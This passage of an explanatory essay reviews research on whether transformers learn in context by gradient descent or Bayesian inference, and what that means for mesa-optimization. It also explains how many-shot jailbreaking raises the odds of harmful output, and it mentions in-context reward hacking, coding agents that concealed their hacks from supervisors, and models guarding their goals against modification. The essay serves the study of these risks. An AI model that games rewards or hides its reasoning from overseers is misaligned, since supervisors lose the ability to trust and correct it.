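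von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this equivalence for inputs of any number of dimensions. (They average the error over the examples instead of adding it up, which only rescales the step.) They then tested whether training finds this solution without help. They trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with ten examples and a new rule to infer, and compared it with a layer whose weights they had set by hand to perform one gradient step.

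The two layers made almost identical predictions and responded in the same way to small changes in the input. They also performed equally on inputs larger than any in training, where both got worse. The researchers could average the two sets of weights, after a simple rescaling, without raising the error. These results are much stronger evidence than similar scores alone, because different algorithms can reach the same score.

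The evidence still comes from a very simple network. A single layer of linear attention can compute only a narrow range of functions, including one gradient step on a linear rule, so training had few good alternatives to find. Ordinary transformers apply a softmax, which turns the matches into positive shares that add up to 1, and the fit to gradient descent was worse with it.

Deeper linear networks did better than plain gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues compared them with GD++, a modified version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. They had to tune ten extra numbers to match a five-layer network almost perfectly. The network has many more weights than that, but the tuning still gives the theory some freedom to fit whatever training produced.

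### What larger networks learned

Experiments on regression had already made such comparisons possible. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) gave a transformer input-output pairs from random linear rules in 20 dimensions and compared its predictions with those of standard methods. One was least squares, which chooses the rule with the smallest total squared error and is the best possible method for this problem.

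*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) tested which learning method a trained transformer most resembles. On problems with eight dimensions and no noise, the predictions of a 16-layer network closely matched those of least squares. They matched a single gradient step or copying from the nearest examples much less well. When there were too few examples to determine the rule, the network's predictions still matched the least-squares solution with the smallest weights that fit the examples.

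The claim that transformers learn by gradient descent is too simple even for regression, because the method they resembled changed with the number of layers. One-layer networks most resembled a single step of gradient descent, though not very closely. Networks with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, and those with eight or more resembled ordinary least squares.

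Akyürek and colleagues also used probes to examine the network. Probes are small separate networks trained to recover a quantity from the activations. In four-dimensional problems, a probe could recover a summary of the examples by about layer 7 and the fitted weights by about layer 12, which is the order in which a regression program would compute them. Probes worked much less well on a network whose examples always followed the same rule, so it had nothing to infer. As with the bandit agents, finding a quantity in the activations does not prove that the network uses it.

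*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) more directly disputes the claim that transformers learn gradient descent. It argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the example above, the curvature is 1² + 2² = 5. Dividing the slope of 10 by 5 gives w = 2, so a single step reaches the right answer. If the paper is right, the inner process is still optimization, but it is faster than gradient descent.

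All these networks had trained on regression prompts, so their designers had in effect asked for a learning algorithm. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models are trained. Each item was a list of numbers, and each sequence had its own random rule for turning one item into the next, so a network had to infer the rule from earlier items and could not memorise it in advance.

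They found that the first layer combined each item with the one before it, which in effect produced a set of worked examples of what follows what. Later layers used these pairs to improve the prediction. In a standard seven-layer network with softmax, the error fell as the sequence got longer, almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the optimization method the researchers had derived. They had tuned that method to predict well, not to imitate the network.

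Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly. A network with one ordinary layer and one of these new layers predicted better than the standard network with seven layers. This fits their theory, because if the ordinary layers are optimizing slowly, replacing them with an exact optimizer should help. They concluded that they had found a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization, and added that more work was needed on mesa-optimization outside such controlled settings.

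### Tests on a language model

Even if a transformer can run an algorithm, training on ordinary text may not teach it to do so. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) makes this point about the early constructions, which need very specific weights. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi broadened this objection and tested it on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta.

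The weights that von Oswald and colleagues set by hand in 2022 were very different from those of a real language model. At LLaMA's size, the construction would need some of its matrices to be more than 99.99 percent zeros, but LLaMA's matrices had far fewer values near zero. The construction's weights also depend on the number of examples, while a language model has to handle any number with the same weights.

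Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. A gradient step that uses all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples changed LLaMA's answers. It changed them more with in-context learning than with two common forms of fine-tuning, whose results can also depend on order.

They then compared learning from the prompt with real fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples. The two methods favoured noticeably different words, and LLaMA usually did better with the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning needed many more of them to catch up:

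| Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | After fine-tuning on 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic (AGNews) | 42% | 69% |
| Judging a speaker's commitment to a claim (CB) | 39% | 72% |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews (SST-2) | 49% | 75% |
| Judging whether one text implies another (RTE) | 36% | 65% |

These results are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against an optimizer inside the network. Such an optimizer would adjust a small temporary model held in the activations, and nobody knows which of LLaMA's weights would correspond to that model. Shen and colleagues tried two plausible groups of weights, acknowledged that they could not test every candidate, and left the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

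Theorists have extended the gradient-descent account beyond linear regression. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product of two inputs with a more flexible measure of similarity. Many few-shot prompts resemble classification more than regression, but any such account still has to pass the tests on models trained on ordinary text.

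### Inferring the task or copying a pattern

In 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. As Shen and colleagues summarise the idea, the examples direct the model to a task it has already learned from its training text. The calculation is the same as for the bandit agents.

Suppose that after "hello ->" a model assigns capitalisation ten times the probability of translation into French. If translation would produce "bonjour" half the time and capitalisation only once in 10,000 times, the example "hello -> bonjour" is 5,000 times as likely under translation. Seeing the example changes the odds from 10 to 1 against translation to 500 to 1 in favour. A single example can therefore have a large effect without teaching the model any French.

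The best evidence for Bayesian behaviour comes from small networks. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to their regression problems, the network's predictions became more cautious by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes, at every level of noise they tried. The evidence in language models is less direct. LLaMA did as well with a few examples in its prompt as after fine-tuning on hundreds. This is easier to explain if the examples mainly identified a familiar task.

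The Bayesian account may also explain why safety training lowered the starting point in many-shot jailbreaking without making the curve less steep. If the odds of a harmful pattern begin at one in a million and each bad example doubles them, about 20 examples bring the odds to even. If safety training lowers the starting odds to one in a trillion, the attacker needs about 40 examples, but each one still doubles the odds. This simple version cannot be the whole explanation, because constant doubling does not produce the power law that Anil and colleagues measured.

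Olsson and colleagues describe a specific circuit, the induction head, which spans two layers of attention. One layer records, at each token, which token came before it. A later layer uses these records to find earlier occurrences of the current token, and raises the probability of whatever followed them. If "Harlow's monkeys" has appeared once in a text, the next "Harlow's" makes "monkeys" more likely. A softer version of the circuit can match similar items as well as identical ones.

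The main evidence is that induction heads appear during training at about the point when in-context learning improves, as von Oswald and colleagues recount. This correlation is strong in models trained on real text, which the regression experiments do not use, but it is weaker evidence that the same circuit explains everything large models do with their prompts.

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) show how these accounts can lead to different behaviour:

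| Method | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 0.1 | 3 |
| Induction head that copies from the closest match | 4 |
| Bayesian estimate, if the noise is as variable as the weight w | 5 |
| Least squares, or one second-order step | 6 |

An induction head can only copy or average the answers it has seen, so it never predicts more than 4. In experiments in 2023, von Oswald and colleagues found that this kind of copying became less accurate as the items gained dimensions, because close matches became rare. The accuracy of least squares hardly changed. But words and phrases recur in text, so copying may work much better there than on lists of random numbers.

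The accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Akyürek and colleagues distinguish what a network computes from how it computes it. Bayesian inference describes the result, and gradient descent is one way to reach it. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the optimizer they found as a form of Bayesian inference. Its first layer performs the same function as the first half of an induction head. A large language model may well use several of these methods, depending on the prompt.

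### Fitting the prompt is not a goal in the world

Suppose the strongest claims about gradient descent are true. The objective that the networks of 2023 minimise is then

```
Σ ½ (prediction of the next item − actual next item)²   over the sequence so far
```

This measures fit to data already in the context. The mesa-objectives that worried Hubinger and colleagues concern outcomes, such as reaching a red object or avoiding modification. Affecting anything beyond its own predictions would not help a network minimise the error above. The network's inner objective is also close to the base objective, which rewards accurate prediction of the next item.

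The two can still differ slightly. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence predictors ordinary regression examples, written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks had learned to pair each item with the next, so they paired each x with its y, but also each y with the unrelated x that followed. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), this adds a false example (2, 2). Least squares then gives w = 14/9 instead of 2, and predicts about 4.7 instead of 6 for x = 3, even before counting the false pair that the new input creates.

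This is a small, harmless example of the problem described in 2019. Training produced an inner objective that suited the training sequences, and when the format changed, the network competently optimized the wrong objective. Von Oswald and colleagues corrected much of the mismatch by changing only the prompt, adding a tuned separator token between examples.

A purely predictive objective can also lead to harmful actions if the model's outputs control something. Suppose a model that only continues the pattern in its context is running a fund. If the context is a record of aggressive trades, the model will make more of them. Its behaviour then works towards profit, although nothing inside it represents profit as an objective.

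### What follows from each definition

The deeper regression networks arguably meet the strict 2019 definition, which requires both a search and an internal objective. The single layer of linear attention is a doubtful case, because it computes the same result as a gradient step but doesn't represent the error or the weight anywhere. Nobody has shown that language models learn from examples in the prompt by such a search.

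A looser definition of mesa-optimization includes any learning process that training has produced inside a network. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) observes that ordinary least squares could also be called an in-context learner, since it takes examples and returns a prediction. The trained networks differ in that optimization over many prompts produced their method, whereas a person wrote down least squares. The bandit agents of 2016 and GPT-3 both meet this looser definition.

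If the strict definition is right, in-context learning gives little reason to think that language models have hidden goals, and the argument about deceptive alignment needs separate evidence. But a prompt can still cause harmful behavior in a model that contains no search. Copying a pattern is enough for many-shot jailbreaking, and a rule that responds to scores is enough for in-context reward hacking.

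Models that reason in writing before they answer complicate the strict definition of mesa-optimization. Such a model can list several plans, compare them against a goal in its prompt and choose one. This is search in the ordinary sense, but part of it takes place in the context, and the objective may come from there too. Supervisors can read that part, unlike a search hidden in the activations. However, the written reasoning may leave out what matters, as it did when coding agents concealed their hacks.

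Under the loose definition, mesa-optimization has been routine since GPT-3, so the label alone is no longer a reason for alarm. The 2019 paper still applies where its arguments require only learning at run time, as with the need to test systems over longer runs and in more varied situations. Its arguments about a model protecting its goal from modification require much more than run-time learning.

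One participant in the 2020 debate thought it was partly good news that inner learning had appeared early, because researchers might have time to develop countermeasures while the systems were still weak. That hope is reasonable for learning from the prompt, which researchers can now study in any chatbot. It is less reasonable for hidden goals that persist through training, because studying a model that merely follows its examples gives researchers little practice in finding such goals.
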